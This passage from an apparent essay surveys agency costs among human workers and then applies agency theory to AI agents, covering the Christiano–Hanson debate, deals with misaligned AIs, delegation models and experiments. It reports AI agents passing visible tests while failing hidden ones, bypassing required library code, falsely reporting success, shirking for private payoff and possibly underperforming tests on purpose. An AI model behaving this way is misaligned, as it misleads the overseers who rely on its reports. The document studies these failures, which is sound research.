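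*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) used data on both theft and sales from 392 restaurants in five American chains that installed software to detect theft by servers. In the most common trick, a customer pays for a drink, and the server then moves that drink on the computer to the bill of another table that ordered the same thing. The restaurant's records show one drink sold, and the server keeps the money for the other. The software sent managers a weekly report naming the servers involved. Restaurants got the software in an order set by the vendor's installation schedule, not by how much theft they had, so those still waiting could serve as a comparison group.

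The vendor also ran its software on old records, so the researchers could see theft that managers had not known about. Detected theft averaged $108 per restaurant per week, or 0.25% of revenue. The software flagged only the most blatant cases, to avoid false accusations, and managers believed true losses were considerably larger. After installation, detected theft fell by $24 a week (22%), while revenue rose by $2,975 a week (about 7%).

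The rise in revenue is more than 100 times the fall in detected theft. Pierce and colleagues suggest that the software may have stopped a lot of theft it never flagged, or that servers who could no longer steal may have worked harder for tips. Tips rose slightly as a share of the bill, which supports the second explanation. Either way, the restaurants had been losing money through their servers' hidden actions.

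The 7% may still overstate the loss. When the researchers followed individual servers, sales rose by only $2.02 per hour worked. With about 15 servers each working 22 hours a week, that comes to roughly $690 a week per restaurant, less than a quarter of the rise in revenue. Some of the remainder may come from longer hours, since servers with no record of theft worked 2.25 more hours a week after installation. The loss from theft and slack was therefore probably between 2% and 6% of sales with monitoring in place. Even a loss of that size matters to restaurants, which have thin margins. The researchers calculate that the rise in drink sales alone, $927 a week, would raise a typical restaurant's operating profit by at least 36%.

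Changes in who was working explain little of the fall in theft per hour, which was almost the same whether or not the researchers held the individual server constant. The 2015 published version of *Cleaning House* also attributes the improvement mainly to changed behaviour. Servers with a record of theft were more likely to leave, apparently by choice. Few managers fired anyone, because replacing every thief would have meant replacing much of the staff. Many just let staff know that the software existed.

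Two differences may explain why a warning was enough for servers when a camera alone did so little for teachers. The servers risked an accusation of theft backed by records, and they could replace the lost income honestly by selling more, which earned them more tips.

### Ordinary slack

Experiments usually take place where someone already suspects a problem, so surveys give a better idea of how common shirking is, though they are worse at identifying its cause.

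For the largest survey of absence, Chaudhury and colleagues (2006) sent inspectors on almost 70,000 surprise visits to primary schools and clinics in six poor countries. On average, teachers were absent 19% of the time and health workers 35%, as summarised in J-PAL's *Showing Up is the First Step*. The rate for teachers in India was 24%, which Duflo and colleagues judge too high for official duties elsewhere to explain fully. These rates overstate shirking by including staff on official duties elsewhere, and understate it by missing people who turn up and do nothing.

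People who do turn up don't work all the time. *Not Working at Work* (Burda, Genadek and Hamermesh, 2016) uses the American Time Use Survey to study the time that employees spent at work without working between 2003 and 2012, and describes it as substantial. Survey respondents report their own activities, and may prefer not to record their idleness.

The link with unemployment makes it hard to call all of this time shirking. Shapiro and Stiglitz's model implies that workers should shirk less when jobs are scarce, because losing a job then hurts them more. Burda and colleagues found that fewer people loafed when unemployment was high, but those who still loafed did so for longer, which more than offset the drop in their number (Government Executive, 2016). One plausible reason is that employers keep staff on through a slump without enough work for them. In that case, employers pay for idle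 time even though workers aren't withholding effort.

Public purchasing can waste a lot of money even when no official profits from it. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), in *Active and passive waste in government spending*, compared the prices Italian public bodies paid for standardised goods, since quality can't easily explain price differences between such goods. They call waste active if it benefits the official responsible, as a bribe does, and passive if it doesn't. A national purchasing agency had begun to offer public bodies ready-made deals, which helped the researchers distinguish the two. Officials who profited from high prices had reason to avoid these deals, while those who were merely overpaying had reason to welcome them.

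Passive waste made up 83% of the total. In an earlier version of the study, the central administration paid at least 22% more for these goods than semi-autonomous agencies did, so at least 18% of its spending on them was excess. If the same split applied to that excess, about 3% of the spending would be active waste and 15% passive.

An auditor who looked only for corruption would therefore miss most of the loss. The result is the clearest evidence from human organisations that a principal's loss can be several times larger than the agent's rent. But passive waste is broader than agency cost. It includes officials who can't be bothered to find a better price, which is shirking, as well as those who don't know how or whose rules forbid it. Bandiera and colleagues found that the price differences were related to how each body was governed, so incentives or rules probably explain some of them.

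### Managers

Experiments on company managers, Jensen and Meckling's original subject, are rare because few boards would randomise their chief executive's pay. In *Agency Costs and Ownership Structure*, Ang, Cole and Lin (2000) used a comparison that Jensen and Meckling had suggested. A manager who owns the whole firm bears the full cost of any waste, so such firms can serve as a benchmark with no agency cost. Ang, Cole and Lin compared operating expenses as a share of sales, and sales as a share of assets, across ownership types in 1,708 small American corporations. Agency costs were higher when an outsider ran the firm, and they fell as the manager's ownership share rose. Monitoring by banks seemed to reduce these costs slightly.

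These are correlations, and firms that hire outside managers may differ in other ways. The benchmark is also imperfect. When an owner buys himself an expensive company car, the firm's expenses rise, but this isn't an agency cost because he is spending his own money.

For large companies, economists use structural estimates, in which they assume a model of how owners and managers behave and find the values that best fit the data. Gayle and Miller (2009) took this approach in *Has Moral Hazard Become a More Important Factor in Managerial Compensation?*, using records of executive pay and company performance from two periods spanning 60 years. They concluded that the growth of firms explains most of the rise in executive pay, partly because conflicts between shareholders and managers do more damage in a larger firm. They assumed that owners choose pay schemes that induce managers to work, so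 their model contains no idle managers, and the damage one would do has to be inferred. This approach can capture the cost of preventing shirking, which a count of bad conduct would miss, but an error in the model would carry over into the estimate.

### Comparing the losses

Losses of output, time and money are not interchangeable. Teachers who miss some share of the school year may reduce their pupils' learning by more or less than that share, and overpaying for a desk wastes money without making the desk less useful.

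| Setting | Share of output | Share of time | Share of spending or revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| US glass installers on hourly pay | 18% less than on piece rates | – | – |
| US restaurants before theft monitoring | 2–6% less in sales than with monitoring | – | 0.25% in detected theft |
| Rajasthan teachers on flat pay | – | 42% absent (21% with cameras and daily pay) | – |
| Teachers in six poor countries | – | 19% absent | – |
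| Health workers in six poor countries | – | 35% absent | – |
| Purchasing by Italy's central administration | – | – | At least 18% of spending was excess, mostly passive waste |

The figures for installers and restaurants measure how much a particular reform recovered. They understate what employers lost to shirking because they leave out any that continued afterwards. In another way they overstate the loss, because they don't subtract the pay that employers must usually offer workers for the extra effort, and the two errors may not cancel out.

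The figures exclude the cost of supervisors and of wages high enough to keep workers honest, so they correspond most closely to the residual loss in Jensen and Meckling's sum of agency costs.

The workplaces studied are also a selected group, because managers adopt reforms where they expect a benefit and researchers need good records. Safelite is an extreme case on both counts. Lazear noted that the rise in profits implies that the old pay scheme had been a mistake, so 18% is probably more than a typical firm would recover by switching. Jobs in which care is hard to measure, such as surgery and software engineering, are almost absent from this evidence, although in theory hidden action matters most there.

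### When monitoring backfires

Closer control can reduce effort as well as increase it. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) showed this in a laboratory experiment. One participant, the agent, was given some money and chose how much to pass to another, the principal, who received double that amount. A purely selfish agent would pass on nothing. Before the agent chose, the principal could set a low minimum or leave the choice free.

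Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. Most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. A high enough minimum made up for the lost goodwill, so the principal's earnings did not always fall as control increased. Weak control was the worst choice because it offended willing agents and extracted little from selfish ones.

Strong incentives can also provoke new misconduct. In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, Flory, Leibbrandt and List studied more than 80 workers who made over 6,500 calls to donors. Some earned a fixed wage, and others were paid according to how they did relative to their colleagues. Relative pay raised productivity but also led to considerable cheating and to workers sabotaging one another. The scheme rewarded workers as much for a colleague's failure as for their own success.

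The field evidence doesn't suggest that monitoring usually backfires. Sales rose in the restaurants, and teaching did not suffer in the schools with cameras. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run experiments on poverty, concludes from several programmes that paying for attendance did not undermine teachers' and health workers' own motivation. Falk and Kosfeld's agents were generous to begin with, so they had more goodwill to withdraw than a teacher who misses two days in five. The risk is greatest where people already do good work without supervision, which is also where Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend weak incentives.

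### The range for human agents

In ordinary firms where someone can count the output, the evidence supports a loss of roughly 2% to 18%. The upper figure comes from a firm with an unsuitable pay scheme, and the cost to that employer was nearer 10% after paying for the extra effort. Typical losses in a competently run firm are therefore more likely to be below 10%. Public services with weak supervision do much worse. Their staff are absent for 19% to 42% of working time, although some of those absences are legitimate. In public purchasing, the less efficient bodies plausibly waste about 18% of what they spend, but part of that is due to poor skills or rigid rules rather than shirking.

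The workers who caused these losses mostly did their jobs, and the losses varied more with working arrangements than with the kind of person employed. The same installers, servers and teachers behaved quite differently once their employers changed what they paid for or could see. Each group also stood to gain or lose something from the change, such as a day's wage or a good tip.

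## The dispute over whether agency theory applies to AI

The installers, teachers and servers in these studies all had pay or a job at stake. An AI agent has neither, so losses measured in firms may be a poor guide to the losses it causes. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether agency theory applies to AI.

### Christiano's forecast and Hanson's objection

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) predicted that AI would go wrong gradually. Machine learning tries many strategies and keeps those that score well, so it works best on goals that people can measure quickly. For example, training a system to reduce reported crime is much easier than training it to prevent crime. At first, people would notice when a measure differed from the real goal and improve it. As the systems grew more complicated, people would have to automate that work too, using another measurable target,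 until they could no longer control the outcome. Training might also produce systems that seek influence, since performing well in training is a good way to gain it. Christiano thought the early stages would look much like "principal-agent problems in human institutions".

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson replied that economists have studied such problems for decades without finding anything like a catastrophe. He argued that when people do twice as much through agents, they plausibly get twice the value, lose twice as much to agency problems and pay twice as much in rents. Suppose a principal loses 10% of a $1,000 job and keeps $900. If a better agent makes the job worth $10,000 and the principal still loses 10%, the principal keeps $9,000. The principal would be worse off with the better agent only if the lost share rose above 91%. Hanson took Christiano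 to be predicting a jump of this kind and knew of no research that supported it.

He also saw no reason why intelligence should raise the lost share. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when agents can hide more, when results are noisier, when people are impatient or dislike risk, and when agents are hard to replace or can easily coordinate. They have not found the same for smarter agents, other things being equal. Their models usually assume an agent who reasons perfectly, yet most still produce only modest rents and losses.

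Hanson's example was a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs ministers to run the kingdom. He suspected that the child would be better off with cleverer ministers, despite understanding far less than they do. He concluded that anyone who thinks AI is different has to show why. He added that even a severe problem would not justify working on it long before anyone knew the details, but this argument has lost its force now that AI agents are in wide use.

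The premise about scale is the easiest to test against the theory. It holds exactly in Baker's model as long as the angle between the proxy and the objective stays the same, because the lost share depends only on that angle. It fails when a more capable agent discovers a new trick, which can turn the surplus negative even though the agent was perfectly rational before and after. "Smarter" can mean reasoning better about a fixed list of actions or having a longer list, and models with perfectly rational agents cover only the first.

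### Christiano's reply and the source of rents

Christiano replied in the comments that the standard models also assume an infinitely smart principal. He said economists would normally represent a cleverer agent as one with more information, so a gap in intelligence should cause the same losses as hidden information. Hanson answered that only some kinds of information, such as what an agent knows about its own effort, cause agency problems, and that cleverer agents need not have more information of those kinds. He added that a few models do pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, but they don't produce huge rents, and he asked for a model that does.

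The example of coding agents supports Christiano on this point. Much of their work is hidden from developers only because developers lack the time to review it.

Christiano also changed the child monarch example, saying that the child suffers when the neighbouring king gets much smarter advisers. To compete, the child has to defer more and more to advisers whose work is too complex for a child to follow. Hanson again wanted a model in which better advisers leave both rulers worse off.

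Christiano and Hanson also disagreed about how large agency rents had to be for Christiano's forecast to hold. Christiano thought ordinary rents were enough if they accumulated as influence. Hanson had read the essay as predicting enormous agency losses. Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading was reasonable, since Christiano had written that people would get richer only "for a while". If ordinary rents are enough, evidence that rents are modest does not contradict the forecast, and the forecast gives no reason to expect unusually large losses while the agents are still doing their jobs.

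Wei Dai questioned whether AI agents would earn any rents to accumulate. He also argued that agents competing for a job should underbid one another until no rent is left, so any rent that survived would look like a monopolist's profit. Carlier and Davidson replied that agency rents don't require a monopoly, only imperfect competition and monitoring. After they corrected their essay, Dai still wanted a model in which poor monitoring alone produces the rent.

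In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, unemployed workers would take the job for less, but the employer turns them down because they would shirk at the lower wage. Employed workers therefore earn a rent, which is the pay above what they would accept. Competition can remove this rent if workers pay a deposit up front, as Becker and Stigler proposed. An AI agent has nothing to deposit, so competition alone may not eliminate its rent, provided that it responds to rewards and penalties at all.

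### Enforcement and missing models

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected that Hanson had looked only at places where institutions are strong. Child monarchs, for example, have often fared badly at the hands of officials who were supposed to serve them. Richard III, the protector of Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, a kingdom in what is now Thailand, deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents whom courts or rivals can punish, and that powerful AI agents might escape punishment.

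These cases show that an agent can ruin a principal, but not that cleverer agents do so more often. One commenter pointed out that the useful comparison is between how often ministers deposed child rulers and adult rulers. If the rates were equal, the gap in ability would not seem to matter, but nobody in the exchange had the figures. Hanson made a similar point about averages and added that plenty of agency research does not assume enforceable contracts.

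Carlier and Davidson accepted that most agency models assume agreements can be enforced, but did not think this was the main flaw in Hanson's argument. They argued that enforcement is plausible while AI systems are about as smart as people, or if other powerful AI systems do the enforcing, and that people who could not enforce agreements with AI agents would soon stop using them. The last argument is more convincing when an agent visibly steals something than when it skips a check and nobody notices.

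Their own main objection was that the relevant models hardly exist. After a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Small changes in a model's assumptions can also change its conclusions completely. They therefore doubted that anyone could say in general how large AI agents' rents will be.

They were also concerned about principals who do not know what an agent might do. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, someone asks a machine to make the oceans less acidic, and it does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Almost every agency model rules out such surprises by giving the principal a complete list of the agent's possible actions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a related point in a comment on Hanson's post.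 A rational principal can always decline to delegate, so in the standard models delegation never leaves the principal worse off than having no agent. The absence of disasters from these models is therefore no evidence about how likely disasters are.

Carlier and Davidson doubted that adding unawareness to the models would help, because once a modeller assumes that the agent has a harmful action the principal doesn't know about, the harm follows almost immediately. Hanson replied that supply and demand is also a simple model but still useful. He added that real employers are often unaware of what their staff could do, so economists would already have built models with unawareness if the standard ones missed much of what happens.

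Hanson's reply works reasonably well for mild misalignment, because skipping a check or inflating a report is a familiar kind of misconduct. The researcher Ben Garfinkel offered some historical support for it, pointing out that people have relied on more proxies and optimised them harder since the industrial revolution, yet life has mostly improved. But agency theory is based on experience with human agents, so it can't be used to predict how often AI agents will find actions that nobody foresaw.

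### What differs when the agent is an AI

An employer mostly has to accept workers' preferences as they are, while a developer can change what an AI agent tends to do. One commenter on Carlier and Davidson's essay argued that the "contract" with an AI agent is really its motivation. On this view, enforcement is not a problem because the developer sets the motivation directly and the agent has reason to keep it.

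Developers cannot precisely control an AI's motives, because training also rewards shortcuts that graders miss. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) calls the motives behind these shortcuts "fitness-seeking", because they centre on doing well in training and tests, and describes the behaviour as still somewhat incoherent. A wage model assumes stable preferences, so it fits such AIs only approximately.

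Correction also works differently. Firing a dishonest server removes one server, but retraining a model can change every copy of it, so catching one case of misconduct is worth much more when the agent is an AI. However, retraining can also teach the model to avoid being caught. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) point out in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that this can happen even if the model doesn't understand its situation. Developers train away only the misconduct they detect, so after many rounds the misconduct that remains is the kind that occurs where oversight is weak.

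Carlier and Davidson noted that each added human worker has to be taught, while an AI agent is easy to copy. Easy copying should reduce rents by making capable agents plentiful. But copies of the same model tend to take the same shortcuts, so the principal gains nothing by replacing one copy with another, and useful competition has to come from models that behave differently.

### Substitutes for pay

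Carlier and Davidson suggested that computing capacity could replace a wage, but this works only if the agent wants capacity and can keep it. Many agents are switched off when a task ends, so they have no obvious way to save. Hanson expected most of the wealth that AI produces to go to its owners, much as slave owners took most of what slaves earned above subsistence. Capacity is also a risky form of payment because an agent could use it to run more copies of itself.

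Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes explicit deals with misaligned AI systems, paying them to reveal their misalignment and help with safety. A system too weak to take over may have no better option than to accept, but one that could take over would probably refuse or demand a large share of control over the future.

Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AI systems at Redwood Research, told the news site Transformer in *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that the systems only have to respond to incentives. So neither side of the dispute needs to settle whether AI systems have feelings.

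Trust is the harder problem. A system that thinks a promise has only a 50% chance of being kept needs an offer twice as large, assuming it doesn't mind risk. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains that AI systems have little basis for trust because people control so much of the information the systems receive. Bonds posted by workers have a similar weakness, since they also depend on trust in the employer. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* tries to make companies' offers believable. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can complete soon and verify, instead of long-term promises.

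Such deals are meant for schemers. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) makes a proposal better suited to mild misalignment. If an agent mainly wants a high score, developers could give it one for every task, unless they catch it undermining their control. They could record the score in a training update that they never deploy, so the reward would require few resources and leave the model in use unchanged.

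The scheme resembles Shapiro and Stiglitz's wage premium because it gives the agent something to lose. Suppose the best outcome the agent could get from a task is worth 1 to it, and cooperation earns 0.9. Successful cheating earns at most 1 and getting caught earns nothing, so cheating is worthwhile only if the agent has more than a 90% chance of escaping detection. If cooperation earns 0.99, that chance must exceed 99%. The threshold also depends on the agent's trust in the developers. An agent that sees only a 50% chance that they will deliver the reward would cheat if its chance of escaping detection were above about 50%.

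This threat deters attempts to escape control but not careless work, since the agent would still get its high score for that. Redwood Research hopes that an agent with a guaranteed score would have less reason to inflate its results and could focus on the real task. For agents that are otherwise helpful, it suggests giving no performance bonus at all, so that the quality of the work doesn't depend on what graders can check. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for a fixed fee, and it likewise depends on the agent doing decent work without a bonus. Redwood Research concedes that a satisfied agent might get lazier, for example by giving up after its code has failed the tests many times. More training might fix this, but could also make the agent care about its score again.

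Finding out what an agent wants is difficult too. When Redwood Research offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice of rewards for answering a history question, the model mostly denied having preferences. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, and in the other it chose nothing. Satisfying only some of an agent's motives is also risky. If 90% of its motivation is a wish for high scores and 10% is a wish for power, guaranteeing it a high score could leave the wish for power to drive its behavior. The proposal is reasonable to test, but Redwood Research has not yet measured whether satisfied agents cut fewer corners.

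### Newer models of delegation to AI

Economists and philosophers have since built models in which the principal does not know what the agent wants. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) asked when a person should prefer an AI agent's choice to her own in every possible decision. They proved that this requires near-perfect alignment. If she learned exactly what the agent believes and wants, whenever she strictly preferred one option to another, the agent would have to prefer it too. Roughly, if they disagreed about even one pair of options, one could construct a decision in which the agent's choice would be worse for her. The proof assumes that both maximise expected value and that the range of possible decisions is wide.

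A mildly misaligned agent fails this test, as any human employee would. Limited delegation can still be worthwhile, but not always. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −$5, $3 or $8, which earns her $2 on average. She could instead let Bob decide whether to open it. Bob knows one amount that is not in the box, but he is equally likely to overvalue the contents by $4 or undervalue them by $3. He would earn her $2.33 on average if he shared her values, but his biases reduce that to $1.92, so she should decide for herself.

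In another example, Bob shares Alice's values and can reach two good boxes that she can't. She would average $0.67 per box on her own and $1.90 through him, so she would gain even if he charged her $1 each time. An agent that reaches better opportunities can be worth using despite a substantial agency cost.

Bergemann and colleagues study how much freedom an AI agent should have. Suppose a company lets an agent decide how much to spend on a job. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and only the agent knows it. The agent wants to overspend by either $100 or $300, with equal probability, and the company doesn't know which. The company can cap the spending. A lower cap prevents more waste but also blocks more of the spending the job needs.

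If the company wants to minimise the average squared error, the best cap for a known bias is $1,000 minus that bias. For an unknown bias, it is $1,000 minus the square root of the average squared bias, which comes to $776.

| Arrangement | Cap | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| No agent, always spend $500 | – | $289 |
| Agent without a cap | None | $224 |
| Agent with one cap | $776 | $182 |
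| Agent whose bias the company knows | $900 or $700 | $177 |

The biased agent is worth using even without a cap, and a single cap gives the company most of what it would gain from knowing the bias. Offering separate caps would not help while the bias is hidden, because every agent would choose the looser one. Bergemann and colleagues prove that no menu of permissions does better than a single cap when the possible biases are small enough.

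Agents may also differ in ability, and a capable agent can deliberately fail a test that a weaker one cannot pass. If more capable agents are less biased, the company can loosen the cap as test scores rise. No agent then gains by underperforming, and testing works as well as knowing each agent's ability and bias. If more capable agents are more biased, the company would want to tighten the cap as scores rise, but capable agents could then fail on purpose to get a looser cap. Testing is then useless, and the company does best with the same cap for every agent. In this model, as Hanson argued, greater capability does not by itself make the agency problem worse, but it does when bias grows too.

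Bergemann and colleagues also consider rewards that cost nothing and have no upper limit, since a developer can raise a training reward without spending money. Human employers cannot do this because large bonuses are expensive. If several agents hold suitably different beliefs about one another, the developer can score their reports against each other and obtain any behaviour the agents are capable of. Bergemann and colleagues present this result as a theoretical benchmark.

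Another of their results is relevant to the shortage of models with a weaker principal. A weak AI monitor supervises a stronger agent. The monitor can detect the agent's bias but doesn't know the right action, and it may be biased itself. The human gives the monitor a menu of reward schemes, each designed to cancel one possible bias in the agent. If the monitor picks the wrong scheme, the agent will sometimes take an extreme action that the monitor dislikes. The monitor therefore chooses honestly, and the agent does exactly what the human wants. The human needs to know only how large the monitor's bias could be. This supports Hanson's view that a weaker overseer need not suffer large losses, although it is generous to assume that the monitor can read the agent's bias perfectly.

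Rewards can depend only on what someone measures. The model also covers a single round, whereas real developers change the rules after seeing how agents behave.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI that either wants to help or wants to do as much harm as possible. A doctor knows that a risky treatment helps 40% of patients, but not which ones. Treating a patient it helps is worth 1, treating any other patient is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. Without further information, the doctor should treat nobody. The doctor then gives the AI another fact about each patient, which splits the patients into one group with 40% of them and another with 60%, and asks the AI how each group responds to the treatment.

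In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, a helpful AI reports this, and the doctor gains 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI could instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie matches what the doctor already knows. The doctor then treats the whole larger group, none of whom benefit, and loses 0.6 per patient. If these were the only two possibilities, the doctor should consult the AI only if it is more than 60% likely to be helpful.

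The doctor can reduce the risk by limiting how many patients the AI can affect. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment and the AI sees only one fact, which distinguishes 1% of patients from the rest. The AI cannot persuade the doctor to treat the other 99%, because the doctor would do so only if at least half of them needed treatment, and the doctor knows that only 25% of all patients do. The AI can therefore cause wrong treatment for at most 1% of patients, though it can also help at most 1%. The protection is weaker when half of all patients need treatment, because the AI can then make a false case for treating either group. A mildly misaligned agent isn't trying to cause harm, so the harm it does should fall well short of this worst case.

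These models account for uncertainty about the agent's alignment, but they do not fully address Carlier and Davidson's objection about unaware principals. The company in the spending example may not know which actions its agent can take, but it knows every action that might be available to the agent. The doctor knows exactly how the AI's report will affect treatment. A spending cap would not help a company whose agent had found a way to spend money outside the company's accounts.

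## Controlled tests of AI agents whose work is only partly checked

An experimenter can give the same AI agent the same task many times and change one condition, which no employer can do with a worker. This helps show why an agent's work falls short where nobody checks it. The agent may be withholding effort (shirking), working for the score instead of the purpose (proxy-seeking), misreading what the principal wants, or lacking the skill. A different change should improve the work in each case.

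| Cause | What should reduce the shortfall |
|---|---|
| Shirking | A bigger stake in the result, or a greater chance of detection |
| Proxy-seeking | Taking the measure away, or extending it to the neglected work |
| Misunderstanding | Stating plainly which requirement comes first |
| Lack of skill | A stronger model, or more computing time |

The contrasts overlap a little. A plain instruction, for example, might also stop an agent that had understood all along.

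### Do AI agents withhold effort?

Phelps and Ranson (2023), in *Of Models and Tin Men*, ran an early experiment on principal-agent conflict in language models. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act in a shopper's best interests and to maximise Shell Oil's profits. The shopper had $50,000 and preferred an electric car, and the shop offered a Tesla and a petrol Porsche. GPT-4 chose the Porsche almost every time. GPT-3.5 chose it in 62–77% of trials when Shell would see its explanation, but in at most 9% when Shell would not.

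GPT-3.5 therefore responded to what a principal could see, as agency theory predicts. But the researchers had written the conflict into the prompt, and buying the Tesla took no more effort than buying the Porsche, so the experiment shows which of two principals each model favoured but little about shirking.

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a game in which an agent can either answer its own question for a reward of 0.35 or look up a hazard that only its partner needs to know about. Looking earns the pair a team reward of 1, and the agent receives a share of it, minus a deduction for the effort. If the share is 40% and the deduction is 0.10, the agent earns 0.30 by looking. A selfish agent would therefore take the 0.35 and leave its partner uninformed, although the pair would gain more if it looked.

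GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, behaved almost exactly like the selfish agent. It never looked when looking would slightly lower its own payoff, and always looked when looking would slightly raise it. Claude Opus 4.8 looked in 46% of the decisions where looking left it worse off, and Claude Fable 5 in 98%. All three models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the difference. Fable 5 was much less generous in the full game, where its partner was another AI agent instead of a script. When the cost of looking was 0.15, it looked only 6% of the time, although both agents would have done better if both had looked.

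GPT-5.6's behavior resembles textbook shirking, but the game assigned it a private payoff to pursue, which users rarely do. The result shows that some models can work out when shirking would increase their payoff. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) offers a little evidence on whether models shirk without being assigned such a payoff. In 240 runs with two models on 60 office-type tasks, mentioning incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Allocating more resources, which in Su's framework can mean a stronger model or more computing time, raised the success rate on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

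That pattern suggests a lack of resources rather than withheld effort. But it is only weak evidence against shirking, because the promises in the prompt had no real consequences, and a sensible worker would ignore such promises too.

### Programs that pass the visible tests

Most of the evidence comes from programming, where researchers can hide some of the tests from the agent. In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues measured the gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed, across about 2,000 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several other models. Visible scores were close to 100% almost everywhere, so nearly all the variation was in the hidden scores.

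The gap was larger on larger projects. Zhao and colleagues measured size by the length of a reference solution. For every tenfold increase in length, the 90th percentile of the gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation, because some short programs have intricate parts and some long ones split easily into separate parts.

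Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to interactions between features, which multiply faster than the features themselves. Having fewer tests per line of code may matter as much. The short projects averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, and the long ones averaged 54 tests for 45,600 lines, so each visible test on a long project had to cover almost nine times as much code. A developer who added tests in proportion to the code might see a smaller rise, but the experiment didn't vary the number of tests and the amount of code separately.

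Lack of skill explains part of the gap, since weaker models matched stronger ones on the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The database result described earlier suggests that incentives matter too. A small gap does not necessarily indicate competence, because a compiler that fails every test has a gap of zero.

A case with human supervision separates the causes better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human oversight, using a well-known set of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible SpecBench tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all the failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The compiler handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined features. The tests used in development checked only valid programs, so neither the model nor its supervisors had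 much reason to notice that the compiler accepted invalid ones. A model able to write the rest of the compiler could probably have added checks for invalid programs, so the incomplete proxy explains the failures better than lack of skill does.

Other benchmarks have much larger gaps. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build other AI agents from a written requirement. The builder could test each new agent on two example cases, and the researchers held back six more. Builds that finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the examples averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. Some contained code that looked complete but did nothing when run, and some builders reported successes that their own records contradicted.

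Even the strongest builder averaged 19.1 points on the hidden cases for new agents, so these tasks were probably beyond the models' ability. More examples and an instruction to test the work changed the scores but left them low, which also suggests a lack of skill. Lack of skill doesn't explain the false reports, because an agent can admit that it failed at a task it cannot do.

Agents are also poor judges of their own work. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents added features to a program in stages and wrote their own tests. An agent's code passed hidden tests 52.9% of the time when its own final tests passed, and 47.9% of the time when they failed. After a failed stage, agents did not notice the earlier error 94.9% of the time. An agent that stops because an uninformative test has passed may sincerely believe it has finished.

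Asking agents to review their own conduct does not reliably stop them from gaming their scores. In an earlier study of 43 tasks in speeding up small routines for graphics chips, Zhao and colleagues counted cases where the routine ran faster alone but the full program did not. These cases fell from 78.5% to 59.1% when the agent had to review each improvement for signs of gaming. On a set of algorithm problems, the same requirement raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. The researchers call all these cases reward hacking, meaning that the agent raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Some may involve no gaming, since a human engineer can also speed up a routine that has little effect on the full program's speed.

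### What changes when agents can run the tests

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) compared the same agents with and without access to a check. The agents had to rebuild a data table, the kind of sortable grid found on many web pages, as a library that other programmers could reuse. They had a complete working version in a different programming framework, so they didn't have to guess how the table should behave. The researchers scored the results with 222 tests.

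Tests of this kind run on a web page, so an agent with access to them also builds a demonstration page. The agent can put the working code in the library, as instructed, or directly in the page, where nobody can reuse it. The tests pass either way, so Ma and colleagues checked whether the page used four parts of each library.

The researchers ran GitHub's Copilot coding agent three times in each condition with each of two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In one condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In another, it could run them and see which passed, but was warned to treat them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the last, the researchers removed the warning and some other guidance.

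| Access to tests | Claude: tests passed | GPT: tests passed | Claude: runs bypassing the library | GPT: runs bypassing the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165–189 | 148–173 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests with warning | 222 | 161–222 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests without warning | 222 | 221–222 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The score of 161 came from a run where GPT never used the tests and built a real library, much like the runs without access. The other 11 runs with access all scored at least 221, but 7 of them bypassed at least one part of the library. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling library code. In 12 parts, the library contained working code that the page ignored, and disabling it changed nothing. When they disabled the resizing code in a library that the page did use, 12 of 29 tests failed.

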